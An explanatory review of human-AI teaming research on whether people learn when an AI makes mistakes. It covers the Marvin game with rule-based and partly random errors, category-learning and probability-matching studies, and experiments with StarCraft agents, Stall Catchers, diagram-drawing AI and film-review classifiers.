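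Complexity does seem to matter for less artificial rules. *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026) describes two experiments, with 40 and 220 people, in which participants had to infer and apply abstract rules. Their success varied widely between problems and was closely related to the rule's complexity. On harder problems they took longer to think and gave more varied answers. Even so, people who got a problem wrong often reached the same wrong answer by similar steps. If users also share false beliefs about an AI's errors, developers could find the common ones by testing a modest number of people, and would learn which mistakes users are likely to miss.

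## What happens when the errors are partly random?

So far, Marvin's errors have followed a strict rule, such as failing on all small circles and nothing else. Bansal and colleagues also ran versions of the game in which the rule had exceptions. Players still learned when Marvin got some small circles right. But when it also made occasional mistakes on other objects, their choices hardly improved.

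The players may have been unable to find the rule among the exceptions, or they may have found it and decided that Marvin was still too unreliable to trust. The published results fit both explanations. Other experiments, in which people had no money to lose, show that random exceptions can stop most people from learning even a very simple rule.

Bansal and colleagues describe each condition by a pair of probabilities, (P(err|not f), P(err|f)). In the clean version, (0, 1), Marvin is wrong about every object the rule covers and right about everything else. In (0, 0.85) and (0, 0.7), it is wrong about 85% or 70% of the objects the rule covers and still right about everything else, so its errors are one-sided. In (0.15, 0.85), it is wrong about 85% of the objects the rule covers and 15% of the rest, so its errors are two-sided.

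With clean or one-sided errors, the share of players who chose the optimal action rose to 100% during the game. With two-sided errors, it stayed close to 50%.

### What counts as the optimal action?

Bansal and colleagues define the optimal policy as that of an oracle who knows Marvin's true error boundary and so always knows when to trust it. This definition becomes ambiguous when the rule for Marvin's errors has exceptions, because the oracle might know only the rule, or might also know whether Marvin is right about each object.

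Suppose the rule is "small circle" and all objects are equally common, so the rule covers a quarter of them. An oracle who knows only the rule would override Marvin on every small circle and accept everything else. Measured against this oracle, a player who does the same chooses optimally 100% of the time in all four conditions. An oracle who also knows the exceptions would accept the small circles that Marvin gets right. Measured against that oracle, the same player chooses optimally 92.5% of the time in (0, 0.7) and 85% in (0.15, 0.85), although nobody could do better using only the features on the screen.

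One remark suggests that Bansal and colleagues used the stricter standard. As evidence that one-sided randomness also makes learning harder, they cite rounds in the (0, 0.7) condition in which Marvin was right but fewer than half of the players trusted it. If the objects in those rounds were small circles, the players were right to override Marvin. It is wrong about 70% of small circles, so trusting it on one loses 10 cents on average. Players who had learned the rule would then look as if they had not, so these rounds are weak evidence that one-sided randomness hurts learning.

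The two-sided result doesn't depend on which standard is used. Players who knew the rule and acted on it would score at least 85% by either one, far above the 50% that Bansal and colleagues found.

### How fast could an ideal player learn?

Exceptions make each round less informative, and Bayesian updating shows by how much. A player weighing two rules starts with some odds between them. After each round, she multiplies the odds by how many times more probable the result was under one rule than under the other.

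Suppose Marvin's errors follow the rule "small circle", but a player thinks the rule could equally well be "small red circle". With three two-valued features there are eight different objects, and the two rules differ only on the small blue circle. It appears once in eight rounds on average, and the other seven objects tell her nothing about which rule is right. Suppose also that she knows the two probabilities of error. How long she needs depends on the condition:

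- **(0, 1):** Marvin is wrong about the first small blue circle, which would be impossible if the rule were "small red circle". This takes about 8 rounds.
- **(0, 0.7):** An error on a small blue circle is still conclusive, but Marvin now gets 30% of them right. The first error takes about 8 / 0.7 = 11 rounds.
- **(0.15, 0.85):** No single result is conclusive. An error on a small blue circle has a probability of 0.85 if the rule is "small circle" and 0.15 if it is "small red circle", so it multiplies the odds in favour of "small circle" by 5.7. A right answer divides them by 5.7.

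In the two-sided case, a lead of two errors over right answers gives odds of 32 to 1, and a lead of three gives 182 to 1, so the player needs a lead of three to pass 100 to 1. Each small blue circle adds 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7 to the lead on average, so she needs to see about 4.3 of them, which takes about 34 rounds.

That is four times as long as with a clean rule, but still only a third of a typical 100-round game, so an ideal player would have most of the game left to choose well. The loss of information therefore explains why players learned more slowly with two-sided errors, but not why they hardly improved.

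Real players have a harder job than this one because they have many more rules to consider, can't keep exact odds in their heads, and don't know in advance how often the rule has exceptions. Even in the one-sided conditions, a player who sees an error on a small blue circle can rule out "small red circle" only if they know that Marvin never fails outside its rule.

### Knowing the rule but overriding anyway

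Two-sided errors also change what a player earns on average by accepting Marvin's answer. The table shows these averages, with the usual gain of 4 cents for a right answer and loss of 16 cents for a wrong one. The last column again assumes that the rule covers a quarter of the objects.

| Condition | Accepting where the rule holds | Accepting elsewhere | Share of all answers that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
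| (0, 1) | −16 cents | 4 cents | 25% |
| (0, 0.85) | −13 cents | 4 cents | 21% |
| (0, 0.7) | −10 cents | 4 cents | 17.5% |
| (0.15, 0.85) | −13 cents | 1 cent | 32.5% |

The best policy in every condition is to override Marvin where the rule holds and accept its answer elsewhere. But with two-sided errors, accepting elsewhere earns only a quarter as much as it does with clean or one-sided errors, because Marvin is right about 85% of those objects and the break-even point is 80%. A player who minds losses twice as much as she enjoys gains needs about 89%, so she will press Compute every time, however well she knows the rule. With clean or one-sided errors, Marvin is never wrong outside the rule, so she will accept all its answers there once she knows the rule.

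Even a player without this dislike of losses might hesitate. In 100 rounds she will see about 75 objects that the rule doesn't cover. If Marvin gets 85% of them right, the standard error is about 4 points, so she can't easily tell whether its true accuracy on such objects is above 80%. If she accepts all 75, she will earn 75 cents on average, but she has about a 9% chance of losing money.

Caution can also produce an average of 50%. If the correct choice is the best one given the rule, a player who always presses Compute is right only for small circles, which is a quarter of the time. If a third of the players followed the rule perfectly and the rest always pressed Compute, the average would be 50%, even though every player might know the rule. A group that ignored the objects would also average 50% if half the players always accepted and half always overrode, or if they all flipped coins.

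Unless Bansal and colleagues adjusted the mix of objects, Marvin was wrong more often in the two-sided condition than in the clean one. This higher error rate may also make players more cautious. Anthis and colleagues showed 577 people a diagram-drawing AI with an error rate of 10%, 30% or 50%, and those who saw more errors were less willing to use it.

Two changes to the game would help separate caution from a failure to learn. The first would pay players in the two-sided condition 8.3 cents for accepting a right answer and take away 20.3 cents for accepting a wrong one. Accepting would then earn about 4 cents on average outside the rule and lose about 16 cents where the rule holds, as in the clean game. Even a player who minds losses twice as much as gains would do better to accept outside the rule. If choices stayed near 50%, low rewards could not be the reason.

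The other change is to ask players in each round whether they think Marvin is right, and to pay a small bonus for each correct prediction with no penalty for a wrong one. A cautious player who has learned the rule would still press Compute but would predict well, whereas a player who has not learned it would predict badly. The question might prompt people to look for a rule, so some players should not be asked. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) calls for more experiments of this general kind, which vary the feedback and the task's structure, because studies of people working with AI have largely neglected learning.

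### Learning when there is nothing to lose

Some older experiments remove the incentive to be cautious. In *The Role of Feedback Contingency in Perceptual Category Learning* (Ashby and Vucovich, 2016), students sorted striped discs into two categories. In the simplest version, discs with narrow bars belonged to category A and discs with wide bars to category B, and the angle of the bars didn't matter. After each answer, the students heard a high or low tone that indicated whether they were right. They earned course credit however well they did, so they had no reason to avoid using a rule they had learned.

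For one group, the researchers picked 20% of the discs in each category at random and swapped their labels. This is close to Marvin's two-sided condition, but with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 instead of 0.15 and 0.85. For another group, 20% of the discs also broke the rule, but most of these had bars of medium width, close to the border between narrow and wide. Both groups saw the same discs, and the best possible score was 80% for each group.

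After 500 discs of practice, the students whose exceptions lay near the border classified 73% of the last 100 correctly. Those with random exceptions classified only 57% correctly, and their accuracy did not improve from start to end. Thirteen of the 20 students in the border group scored above 70%, compared with four of 20 in the random group. Many students in the random group seemed to use bar width, but less consistently. A second experiment, which left out all discs close to the border, again found that most people with random exceptions learned little or nothing.

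These groups were small, but the difference is large, and caution can't explain it. This makes it more plausible that people failed to learn in the Marvin game too. The result is also hard to explain with theories in which people learn from surprise. Random exceptions make both right and wrong answers more surprising, and the rule still holds for four discs in five, so Ashby and Vucovich argue that such theories should predict equal or better learning.

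The experiment also shows that two AIs with the same P(err|f) and P(err|not f) can differ greatly in how easily people learn where they fail. Suppose a program is usually wrong about patients over 80 and usually right about younger ones. If nearly all the exceptions are between 78 and 82, a doctor can expect them there and still be confident that the program is right about a patient of 60 and wrong about one of 90. She can't do this if the exceptions are spread evenly over all ages, since any patient may be one. The two probabilities could be the same in both cases because they average over everyone on each side of the rule.

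Random errors also hurt people who can choose their own tests. *When to trust the data* (Penner and Klahr, 1996) used a task in which people try to discover a hidden rule, such as "numbers in ascending order", by proposing examples and hearing from the experimenter whether each one fits. Half of the 120 students received a false answer in 20% of their trials, after a warning that this might happen. The errors were two-sided, so an example that fit the rule could be called wrong and one that didn't could be called right. Of the students who received false answers, 17% found the rule, compared with 48% of those who always received true answers, even though the first group ran about twice as many tests.

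A false answer in this task is a mistake in the feedback, whereas when Marvin breaks its own rule, the feedback is true and the exception is real. In both cases, the learner has to decide whether a surprising result means that her rule is wrong. Students who received some false answers were less willing to give up a rule. They changed their rule 60% of the time after an answer contradicted it, compared with 73% for students who received only true answers.

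Earlier researchers had suspected that people use the possibility of error as an excuse to keep their favourite idea. Penner and Klahr found only partial support for this. When the hidden rule was broad, 64% of the answers that students marked as false had contradicted them. When the rule was narrow, contradictions were more common, and the figure was 48%.

These students could also repeat a test to check a suspicious answer, although half of those who faced false answers never did. Marvin's players can't, because the game chooses the objects. A player who doubts what she learned from a small blue circle has to wait about eight rounds for another one.

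### Why exceptions favour simple rules

Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues, in *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning*, offer a mathematical account of how people decide whether to change a rule or ignore an exception. Their rational-rules model describes an ideal learner who expects the true rule to be short and expects some examples to be misleading. After seeing some examples, this learner gives each rule a probability proportional to

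P(rule) × e^(−bQ).

P(rule) is the rule's probability before any examples. A random process generates the rules piece by piece, and longer rules are less probable because each extra condition requires more steps. This preference for shorter rules is similar to Feldman's idea that people look for the shortest description. Q is the number of examples that the rule gets wrong, and b controls how much each of them counts against the rule. The chance that any one example is an outlier, which the learner should ignore, is e^(−b). That chance is about 0.25% when b = 6 and about 37% when b = 1.

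Goodman and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with nine examples of objects that do or don't belong to a category. A rule with one condition classifies seven of them correctly, while a rule with four conditions gets all nine right. Before the learner sees any examples, the shorter rule is tens of thousands of times more probable. With b = 6, the shorter rule's two mistakes count so heavily that the longer rule becomes more probable. With b = 1, the learner treats the mistakes as noise, and the four most probable rules each have only one condition.

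The same can happen with Marvin. Suppose it fails on small circles and a player believes that it fails on all circles. With three two-valued features, the model starts with "circle" 16 times as probable as "small and circle". Each large circle that Marvin gets right divides this ratio by e^b. When b = 6, e^b is about 400, so one large circle is enough to change her mind. When b = 1, it is only 2.7, and she needs three. If Marvin's errors are two-sided, it will also be wrong about some large circles, and these mistakes will seem to confirm her rule. As long as she keeps it, she will override Marvin on every circle and earn a third less than she could.

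More practice should eventually correct this. In the model, seeing the same set of examples n times has the same effect as multiplying b by n. People also seem to begin with simple rules and refine them later. In an experiment that Goodman and colleagues reanalyse, two features each gave an imperfect clue to the category, while a combination of two others identified it perfectly. People relied on the single clues early in training and on the combination later. The model describes experienced learners better than beginners, accounting for 95% of the variation in people's final judgements but only 69% in their early ones. Still, it implies that someone who uses an unpredictable AI only briefly may be left with a rule that is too simple.

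Noise may also change which rules are easiest to learn. With b = 3, the model reproduces the usual order of difficulty for Shepard's six types, in which Type II ("red squares and blue circles") is the second easiest. With b = 1, Type II becomes harder than Types III, IV and V. Someone who expects many exceptions will settle for a rough rule with one condition, but neither colour nor shape alone helps predict Marvin's failures when he fails on red squares and blue circles. Goodman and colleagues point out that people also sometimes find Type II harder, when the features are difficult to separate, but they leave open whether the match with the model is a coincidence.

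An ideal learner who weighs every rule will still find the right one eventually. Goodman and colleagues think each person more likely holds only one rule or a few, and exceptions are much more damaging to such a learner. Suppose a player keeps one rule and drops it as soon as it fails. With two-sided errors, even the right rule fails in 15% of rounds, so she will drop it after about seven rounds on average. In the (0, 0.7) condition, where only some small circles are exceptions, she will keep it for about 13 rounds, and in the clean condition she will never drop it. With two-sided errors, she could find and drop the right rule several times in one game. A more stubborn player would keep the right rule but would also take longer to drop a wrong one.

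The best strategy therefore depends on the kind of unreliable feedback. In *Concept identification with reinforcement of hypotheses and misinformative stimulus labeling*, Erickson and Block gave students problems in which no feature consistently indicated the right answer until their responses showed that they were using the correct hypothesis. Students who switched to whatever fitted the latest examples had little difficulty, while those who tried to combine evidence from many trials found the problems hard or impossible. Quick switching worked because the right hypothesis stopped failing once students had found it. With two-sided errors, the right rule continues to fail, so a player has to combine evidence from many rounds to recognise it.

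Noise can lead people to learn more than a short rule. Little and Lewandowsky (2009), in *Better Learning With More Error*, found that unreliable feedback made people notice correlations between features that were no use for the task. With reliable feedback, people focused on the relevant features and missed those correlations. The researchers could model this only by assuming that people remember individual examples and attend to some features more than others. A user of an unpredictable AI might therefore learn a lot about her cases but remain unsure which features go with the AI's mistakes.

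### Probability matching

Someone who knows the rule may still use it inconsistently. If one button is correct 70% of the time and another 30%, the best strategy is to press the better button every time. Many people instead press it about 70% of the time, which psychologists call probability matching. As *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* explains, this lowers the success rate from 70% to 58% (0.7² + 0.3²).

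In the two-sided game, a player who knew the rule perfectly but matched would accept 85% of Marvin's answers outside the rule and 15% of those on small circles, where the rule holds. Each answer she accepted on a small circle would lose her 13 cents on average. If small circles make up a quarter of the objects, she would earn 0.15 cents a round, a fifth of the 0.75 cents she would earn by following the rule every time. Matching would cost her nothing if the errors were clean, because the probabilities would be 0 and 1. With partly random errors, she would still take the better action 85% of the time, so matching alone can't explain an average near 50%.

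Researchers disagree about why people match. *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* (2016) describes matching as a quick intuitive answer. Someone who knows that a light is green three times in four expects three greens in the next four trials, so guesses green three times. *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching* attributes matching mainly to people trying out the other option and giving too much weight to recent results. Either habit would hurt a player in the two-sided game. For example, a player who overweights recent results might start accepting small circles because Marvin has just got one right.

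People don't always match probabilities. In *To maximize or randomize*, Lo, Marlowe and Zhang (2021) found strong evidence of matching in a game with real money, but how much people randomised depended on the payoffs. In *A Re-Examination of Probability Matching and Rational Choice*, Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy found that many people learn to choose the better option every time if they have large incentives, regular feedback and long training. Marvin's players had regular feedback, but they played for only a few cents a round, and a typical game ended after 100 objects.

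## Do people learn an AI's error pattern in more realistic tasks?

People sometimes learn an AI's error pattern in more realistic tasks, but often only with help. In a version of the strategy game StarCraft II, players did not get significantly better at judging when an AI helper would fail until they saw explanations of its actions. In other experiments, people became warier of an AI after seeing its mistakes, but the results don't show that they learned which cases it got wrong.

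These tasks are less tightly controlled than the Marvin game, which makes the findings more relevant to real work but also makes it harder to tell why people did or didn't learn.

### Planted failures in StarCraft II

The StarCraft experiment was part of an explainable AI programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes a small custom game in which two groups of five Marines defend a base against waves of three "roaches". The player can control both groups or hand one of them to an AI agent. After each wave, she earns 20 points for every surviving Marine and up to 100 more depending on the condition of a supply depot.

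The researchers built failures into the agent, using rules that made it stop attacking and walk towards the enemy in certain situations. Under one rule, it failed whenever the player had an odd number of Marines and an enemy was in the bottom left of the map. Other rules depended on the position, health or number of units. The agent did badly in about a third of the waves.

The players had 50 to 100 hours of experience with StarCraft II. They defended the base alone, then with the agent, and then with the agent again after studying explanations of its behaviour. The explanations came with replays in which a player could select any of the agent's actions and see which factors had led to it. Experimenters walked the players through the explanations and asked them to read each one aloud and say what it meant.

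Druce and colleagues found that players' mental models and performance improved with explanations, but showed no significant improvement without them. Players given explanations got better at choosing when to use the agent, and many also learned to prevent its failures. For example, if the agent failed when an enemy was in the bottom left, they used their own Marines to lure enemies out of that corner. In the Marvin game, players can override a wrong answer but can't prevent it, because they can't change the object on the screen.

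The players may have failed to work out the rules by themselves partly because "an odd number of Marines", the condition in the rule about the bottom left, is a strange one to think of. It also switches on or off whenever a Marine dies. The rule has only two literals, so by the count that Bansal and colleagues use, it is as short as "red squares". But the condition is a single one only for a player who thinks to check whether the number of Marines is odd. For a player who tracks which Marines are alive, it has the same form as Type VI, the hardest of Shepard's six types, where the AI fails on objects with exactly one or all three of some properties.

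The feedback was also harder to use than Marvin's. The score for a wave depended on both the player's fighting and the agent's, and the player had to watch both groups at once.

Players' expectations also caused trouble. The AI in commercial games rarely fails badly, and after a few failures some players called the agent terrible and were reluctant to use it. Others explained its failures as they would a person's, saying it got overwhelmed or was scared of the big enemies. Some players understood a correct explanation but rejected it because a human would never fail that way.

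This last reaction doesn't fit the idea that people simply prefer short rules. In the model of Goodman and colleagues, a rule's probability before any evidence depends on how many pieces it takes to build. These players also seem to have considered whether the rule was a sensible reason for the AI to fail. If that makes a rule very improbable at the start, people need much more evidence to accept it, even if it is short.

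The study provides limited evidence about unaided learning. Druce and colleagues give no number of participants or test statistics in this overview, so it is hard to judge how large the improvement was. The explanations also came last, after the players had practised with the agent, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Measuring how much would require a group that kept playing without explanations.

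Planted rules may also be tidier than the failures that arise in training. The same team had earlier trained an agent to play the Atari game Amidar, and it usually finished most of the first level. When the researchers removed enemies or marked parts of the board as already visited, its score fell sharply, although the game was no harder. The agent reacted inconsistently to such changes, and the researchers concluded that it had memorised good moves for familiar situations. The rule that it fails in unfamiliar situations is short, but a user could apply it only if she knew which situations the agent had met in training.

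### Errors that lean towards misses or false alarms

A medical program can miss diseases or raise false alarms, and developers can often trade one kind of error for the other. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested how this trade-off affects the people who use the program. They recruited 58 volunteers from Stall Catchers, an online Alzheimer's research project in which people watch short videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and decide whether the blood is flowing or has stalled.

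The volunteers judged 40 videos alone, then 40 with a simulated AI assistant and the correct answer shown after each video, and finally 40 with the assistant but no correct answers. The assistant was right about 75% of the videos for everyone. Its errors were balanced between false alarms and misses for one group, mostly false alarms for another, and mostly misses for a third. For each recommendation the assistant could make, the table shows how often each version was wrong in a set of 40 videos, half of them stalled.

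| Assistant | Says "stalled" | Wrong when it says "stalled" | Says "flowing" | Wrong when it says "flowing" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced | 20 | 5 (25%) | 20 | 5 (25%) |
| Mostly false alarms | 28 | 9 (32%) | 12 | 1 (8%) |
| Mostly misses | 12 | 1 (8%) | 28 | 9 (32%) |

The assistant's own answer is therefore a clue to whether it is wrong, and the rule has only one condition. For example, users of the version that raises false alarms should be more suspicious when it says "stalled". But the rule is far from perfect, because the assistant is wrong 32% of the time when it says "stalled" (P(err|f) = 0.32) and 8% of the time when it doesn't (P(err|not f) = 0.08). A user who overrode every "stalled" would fix nine errors and create 19.

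The lean can help only if she combines it with her own judgement, and even then it may not help much. Suppose she is right 68% of the time on her own, is equally good at both kinds of video, and makes mistakes unrelated to the assistant's. If it says "stalled" and she thinks "flowing", the odds of 19 to 9 in favour of its answer are almost cancelled by the odds of 68 to 32 in favour of hers, so the two answers are about equally likely. If it says "flowing", she should accept that answer whatever she thinks. Her accuracy can therefore be no better than about 75%, which she would also get by accepting every answer.

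The actual results were close to this. Average accuracy rose from 66% alone to 72% with both the balanced assistant and the one that mostly missed stalls, and from 68% to 77% with the one that mostly raised false alarms. The differences between the three versions were not significant, but the study had so few people that it could easily have missed a real difference. Across all groups, average accuracy with the assistant was 73%, slightly less than people would have got by always accepting its answer.

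Inkpen and colleagues also grouped the volunteers by how well they did alone. The 16 weakest improved from 51% to 67%, and the nine best stayed at 88%. Results varied more among the 33 in the middle. The eight of them who worked with the assistant that mostly raised false alarms improved from 70% to 80%. Six of those eight did better than the assistant, compared with two of the 12 who had the balanced version and five of the 13 who had the one that mostly missed stalls.

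Inkpen and colleagues explain this by noting that the volunteers were better at recognising flowing vessels than stalled ones, so they could reject a false alarm more easily than they could spot a miss. If knowing which kind of error the AI tended to make were enough, the version that mostly missed stalls should have helped equally, because its errors were just as regular. It raised the middle group's accuracy only from 68% to 72%, which was not a significant gain. Eight people are too few to settle the matter, but the result suggests that users can benefit from where an AI's errors fall without having learned an error boundary.

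Other research suggests that people do adapt to whether an aid tends to miss things or raise false alarms. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026) examines this with a simulated task in which people use an imperfect aid to avoid drone collisions. When misses and false alarms are equally noticeable, both reduce trust by a similar amount. However, people act on alarms more often if the aid tends to miss things, and rely on its silence more if it tends to raise false alarms. Both reactions make sense. For example, an aid that mostly misses things is usually right when it does sound an alarm.

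Outside such experiments, an AI's misses and false alarms are often not equally noticeable. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, people searched images for a letter T among L-shaped distractors, with boxes marking what a mock AI had found. They consistently had more trouble detecting the AI's misses than its false alarms. A user can spot a false alarm by checking the boxed letter, but she has to search the whole image to find a missed T. So "it misses small targets" and "it raises false alarms on small distractors" may be equally simple rules, but without feedback the user will see less evidence for the first.

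A regular error can also mislead people who never find out the right answer, because they may take the AI's mistake for the correct way to treat such cases. To test this, Vicente et al. (2025) had 86 medical students classify simulated tissue samples for a fictitious disease. One group had advice from a simulated AI that was systematically wrong about one type of sample and right about the others. Both groups then classified new samples without help, which tested whether the students had kept the AI's bias. In related experiments, people with AI support made more mistakes than people without it, even after a warning that the AI might err. Without feedback, a simple error boundary may therefore do more harm than a random one.

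### Failures on easy tasks

People often expect an AI to find the same tasks hard as they do. Language models and similar tools regularly break this expectation, and researchers call their uneven abilities a "jagged frontier". Anthis and colleagues asked whether people avoid an AI more when it fails on easy tasks than when it fails on hard ones.

Each participant in the experiment saw ten attempts by an AI to draw a diagram from a written prompt. The simplest diagram was three boxes in a row, and the most complex had seven boxes and a fork or similar complication. One, three or five attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. To make the pattern easier to spot, the diagrams appeared from easiest to hardest or the reverse. Participants guessed whether each attempt would succeed and earned 10 cents if they were right.

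They then bid for the chance to use the AI on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price rather than their bid, so people did best by bidding what the chance was worth to them.

The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. If people cared only about their average winnings and expected the same error rate to continue, they would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. They had to write the prompts themselves in this part, so doubts about their own prompts could have lowered all the bids. But such doubts don't obviously explain why the bids fell by only 22% from the lowest error rate to the highest, when the AI's chance of success fell by 44%.

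People bid about the same whether they had seen errors on easy diagrams (23 cents on average) or on hard ones (25 cents). The gap was not significant (p = 0.16), although Anthis and colleagues had predicted that errors on easy tasks would put people off more. They had planned the study to detect a gap of about 5 cents, so it can't rule out a gap of 2 or 3 cents, which is about the effect of two extra errors.

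These averages are weak evidence of whether people learned the pattern. Suppose the AI failed on the five easiest diagrams, and half of the new diagrams are easy and half are hard. Someone who learned this pattern would bid nearly 50 cents on a hard diagram and nothing on an easy one, averaging about 25 cents. Someone who learned only that the AI fails half the time would bid 25 cents on everything. But if prices are spread evenly between 0 and 50 cents, the first person can expect to gain about 12.5 cents per diagram and the second only 6.25. To tell them apart, researchers would have to compare each person's bids on easy and hard diagrams.

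Two experiments from 2006 found that an automated aid's failures on easy trials undermined people's trust in it. People used the aid to search for targets. In one experiment, it missed targets either on easy trials or on difficult ones. In the other, it erred either on difficult trials alone or on both kinds. Anthis and colleagues also cite work by Papenmeier and colleagues and by Raux and Dreyfuss, in which people thought an AI was less accurate if its mistakes were on easy tasks.

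The two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to, because the older experiments measured trust and the 2026 experiment measured what people would pay. People can think less of a tool and still be willing to pay almost as much for it. When Anthis and colleagues asked people before and after the experiment how useful they expected AI to be, errors on easy diagrams had a significantly worse effect on their answers than errors on hard ones (p = 0.036, one-sided test).

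The tasks also give people different reasons to mind an error on an easy case. Someone who can see the target herself knows that the aid has missed something obvious. In the diagram experiment, people watched the AI draw but never drew anything by hand, so a failure on an easy case may have seemed less absurd.

Familiarity with AI may matter too. Among people who had seen five errors, those who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid significantly less if the errors were on easy diagrams. People who followed AI more regularly showed no such difference, perhaps because they had already learned that AI can fail at simple things. When the errors were on easy diagrams, the people with little exposure bid 9 cents less than the others. Anthis and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis with dozens of comparisons. They corrected for the number of tests, but the finding still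 needs a study designed to check it.

It can be a mistake to stop trusting an AI because it fails on easy cases. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, a highly reliable aid made people more accurate on a difficult task than an unreliable aid or no aid. On an easy task, accuracy did not differ significantly among the three conditions. People who can do the easy cases themselves lose little when an AI fails on them, and the AI helps most on the hard cases. A doctor who stops using a program because it gets obvious cases wrong may give up good advice on the hard cases, where she needs it.

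### Alignment and clarity

Anthis and colleagues explain their result with two factors that could affect how people react to a jagged frontier. Alignment is how well the AI's pattern of success and failure matches what the user expected. Clarity is how certain the user is about what the AI can and can't do. A calculator has both, because everyone expects it to be good at arithmetic and useless at conversation. An AI that fails only on the simplest diagrams has poor alignment, but a user can still become certain of where it fails.

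Alignment makes clarity easier to reach, because a user whose expectations are roughly right needs only a few examples to confirm them. If the pattern is unexpected, she needs more experience or more noticeable errors. In the terms used for Marvin, parsimony and low stochasticity should increase clarity, while alignment depends on what the user believed before she saw any errors. A simple rule can therefore be badly aligned, like the one about an odd number of Marines, and a complex rule can be well aligned if it matches something the user already knows, such as which patients are difficult to diagnose.

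In the diagram experiment, both error patterns depended only on the diagram's complexity. Anthis and colleagues think the two were about equally easy to notice, so clarity was similar and only alignment differed. If clarity matters more than alignment, this would explain why bids hardly changed. They expect a lack of clarity to reduce reliance more than a lack of alignment, and they propose a follow-up with errors tied to inconspicuous details, which would test this. The follow-up could also include random errors and people who are told the pattern.

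The StarCraft results show that the two are hard to separate. Players who rejected a correct explanation had clear information about where the agent failed, but the rule was so far from what they expected that they remained uncertain. A rule's alignment with people's expectations can therefore affect whether they believe it, as well as how many examples they need to find it.

A clear error pattern may also make people like an AI less. In *Effect of Errors on the Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems*, Bracamonte, Hidano and Kiyomoto asked people to assess programs that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Participants saw four reviews, along with the words that had most influenced the program's answer. In some versions, these explanations always made the same error of marking "recommend" as a sign of a negative review. In others, the errors involved different words and had no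 pattern.

In an experiment with 289 participants, the recurring error made people less willing to recommend the program. In another, 277 people chose between two programs, one 87% accurate and the other 89%. Fewer chose the more accurate one when its explanations showed the recurring error. More people also cited the highlighted words as a reason for their opinion, which suggests they had noticed the pattern.

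Bracamonte and colleagues varied the errors in the explanations, and the program's answers could be right or wrong in either case. Their participants only judged the programs and never had to decide when to override one. For someone in that position, a visible flaw is a reason to choose a different program. Someone who has to work with the program anyway could use the same flaw to decide which reviews to check. When people are asked which AI they prefer, they may therefore choose the one whose faults they can't see.

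### Errors that cluster in time

Two aids with the same overall reliability can make their mistakes at different times. *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid* (Sanchez, 2006) compared errors spread over a whole session with errors in only its first or second half. Participants operated a simulated farm vehicle, doing one task by hand while an imperfect warning system helped them avoid collisions.

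People trusted the system less, and thought it less reliable, when its errors were more recent. This reaction is sensible if the system has changed, for instance after an update or a change in the weather, but misleading if the errors clustered by chance. If an AI is wrong at random 20% of the time, a user who judges it only by the last ten cases has an 11% chance of seeing no errors and a 12% chance of seeing four or more. She could easily conclude that the AI had become perfect, or much worse, when nothing had changed. The same can happen when errors follow a clean rule, if several cases of the kind the AI gets wrong arrive together.

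Sanchez also found that people relied differently on a system that tended to miss obstacles than on one that tended to raise false alarms, and that the difference depended on whether an alarm was sounding. This fits the later research on drones. Older adults also adjusted to the system, but took longer. Participants who had operated real farm vehicles were less likely to rely on the alarms. They may have trusted their own judgement more, which would be another case where a user's choice depends on her skill as well as her beliefs about the AI.

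People also interpret a run of successes differently depending on where they think it came from. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) showed 900 people identical sequences of outcomes, attributed to an AI, a human forecaster or a random device. A better record raised people's expectations most when they believed the forecaster was human. An AI may therefore need a longer good record than a person to earn the same confidence. Experiments on error patterns rarely account for this, because they usually describe every adviser as an AI.

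### Which experiments vary simplicity or randomness?

Most of these experiments vary properties similar, but not identical, to parsimony or stochasticity. The table describes each experiment in the terms used for Marvin.

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Relation to simplicity and randomness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| StarCraft II (Druce and colleagues) | Whether players had seen explanations | Uses planted rules, but reports no comparison of short and long ones |
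| Stall Catchers (Inkpen and colleagues) | Whether errors were mostly misses, mostly false alarms or balanced | Varies how well the AI's answer predicts its errors, at a fixed 75% accuracy |
| Diagrams (Anthis and colleagues) | Error rate, and whether errors were on easy or hard diagrams | Keeps a clean rule with one feature throughout |
| Film reviews (Bracamonte and colleagues) | Whether errors in explanations had a pattern | Varies randomness, but in the explanations and not in the answers |
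| Farm vehicle (Sanchez) | Type of error and when errors occurred | Varies their order in time, not the features that predict them |

Stall Catchers comes closest to testing the effect of randomness, because the overall error rate stays the same while one visible clue becomes more or less informative. But even the most informative version is much noisier than Marvin's two-sided condition, where the AI is wrong about 85% of the objects the rule covers. The result also depends on how well the volunteers can read the videos themselves, so the study can't show how random errors can be before people stop learning the pattern.

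None of the five compares a short rule for when the AI is wrong with a longer rule at the same error rate. A stronger test could use the diagram task and have the AI fail half the time in every group. For one group, the AI would fail on every diagram with a fork. For another, it would fail on short diagrams with a fork and long ones without a fork, and for a third it would fail at random. Having people bid separately on each kind of diagram would show whether they had learned where the AI fails or only how often.

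## Are the errors of language models simple, complex or random?

Language models make all three kinds of error. They give some wrong answers every time they are asked the question, and others only in some runs. Rules such as "it fails on this type of maths problem" cover only some of the errors and are much less reliable than the rules in the Marvin game.

It helps to ask separately whether a model repeats an error when asked the same question again, and whether its errors on different questions follow a rule a person could state. The table describes four invented models that each give wrong answers 20% of the time.

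| | Errors follow a rule a person can state | Errors follow no such rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Same result in every run** | Always wrong about questions with units of measurement, a fifth of the total | Always wrong about the same fifth of the questions, which have nothing obvious in common |
| **Result varies between runs** | Wrong half of the time about questions with units, two-fifths of the total | Wrong a fifth of the time about every question |

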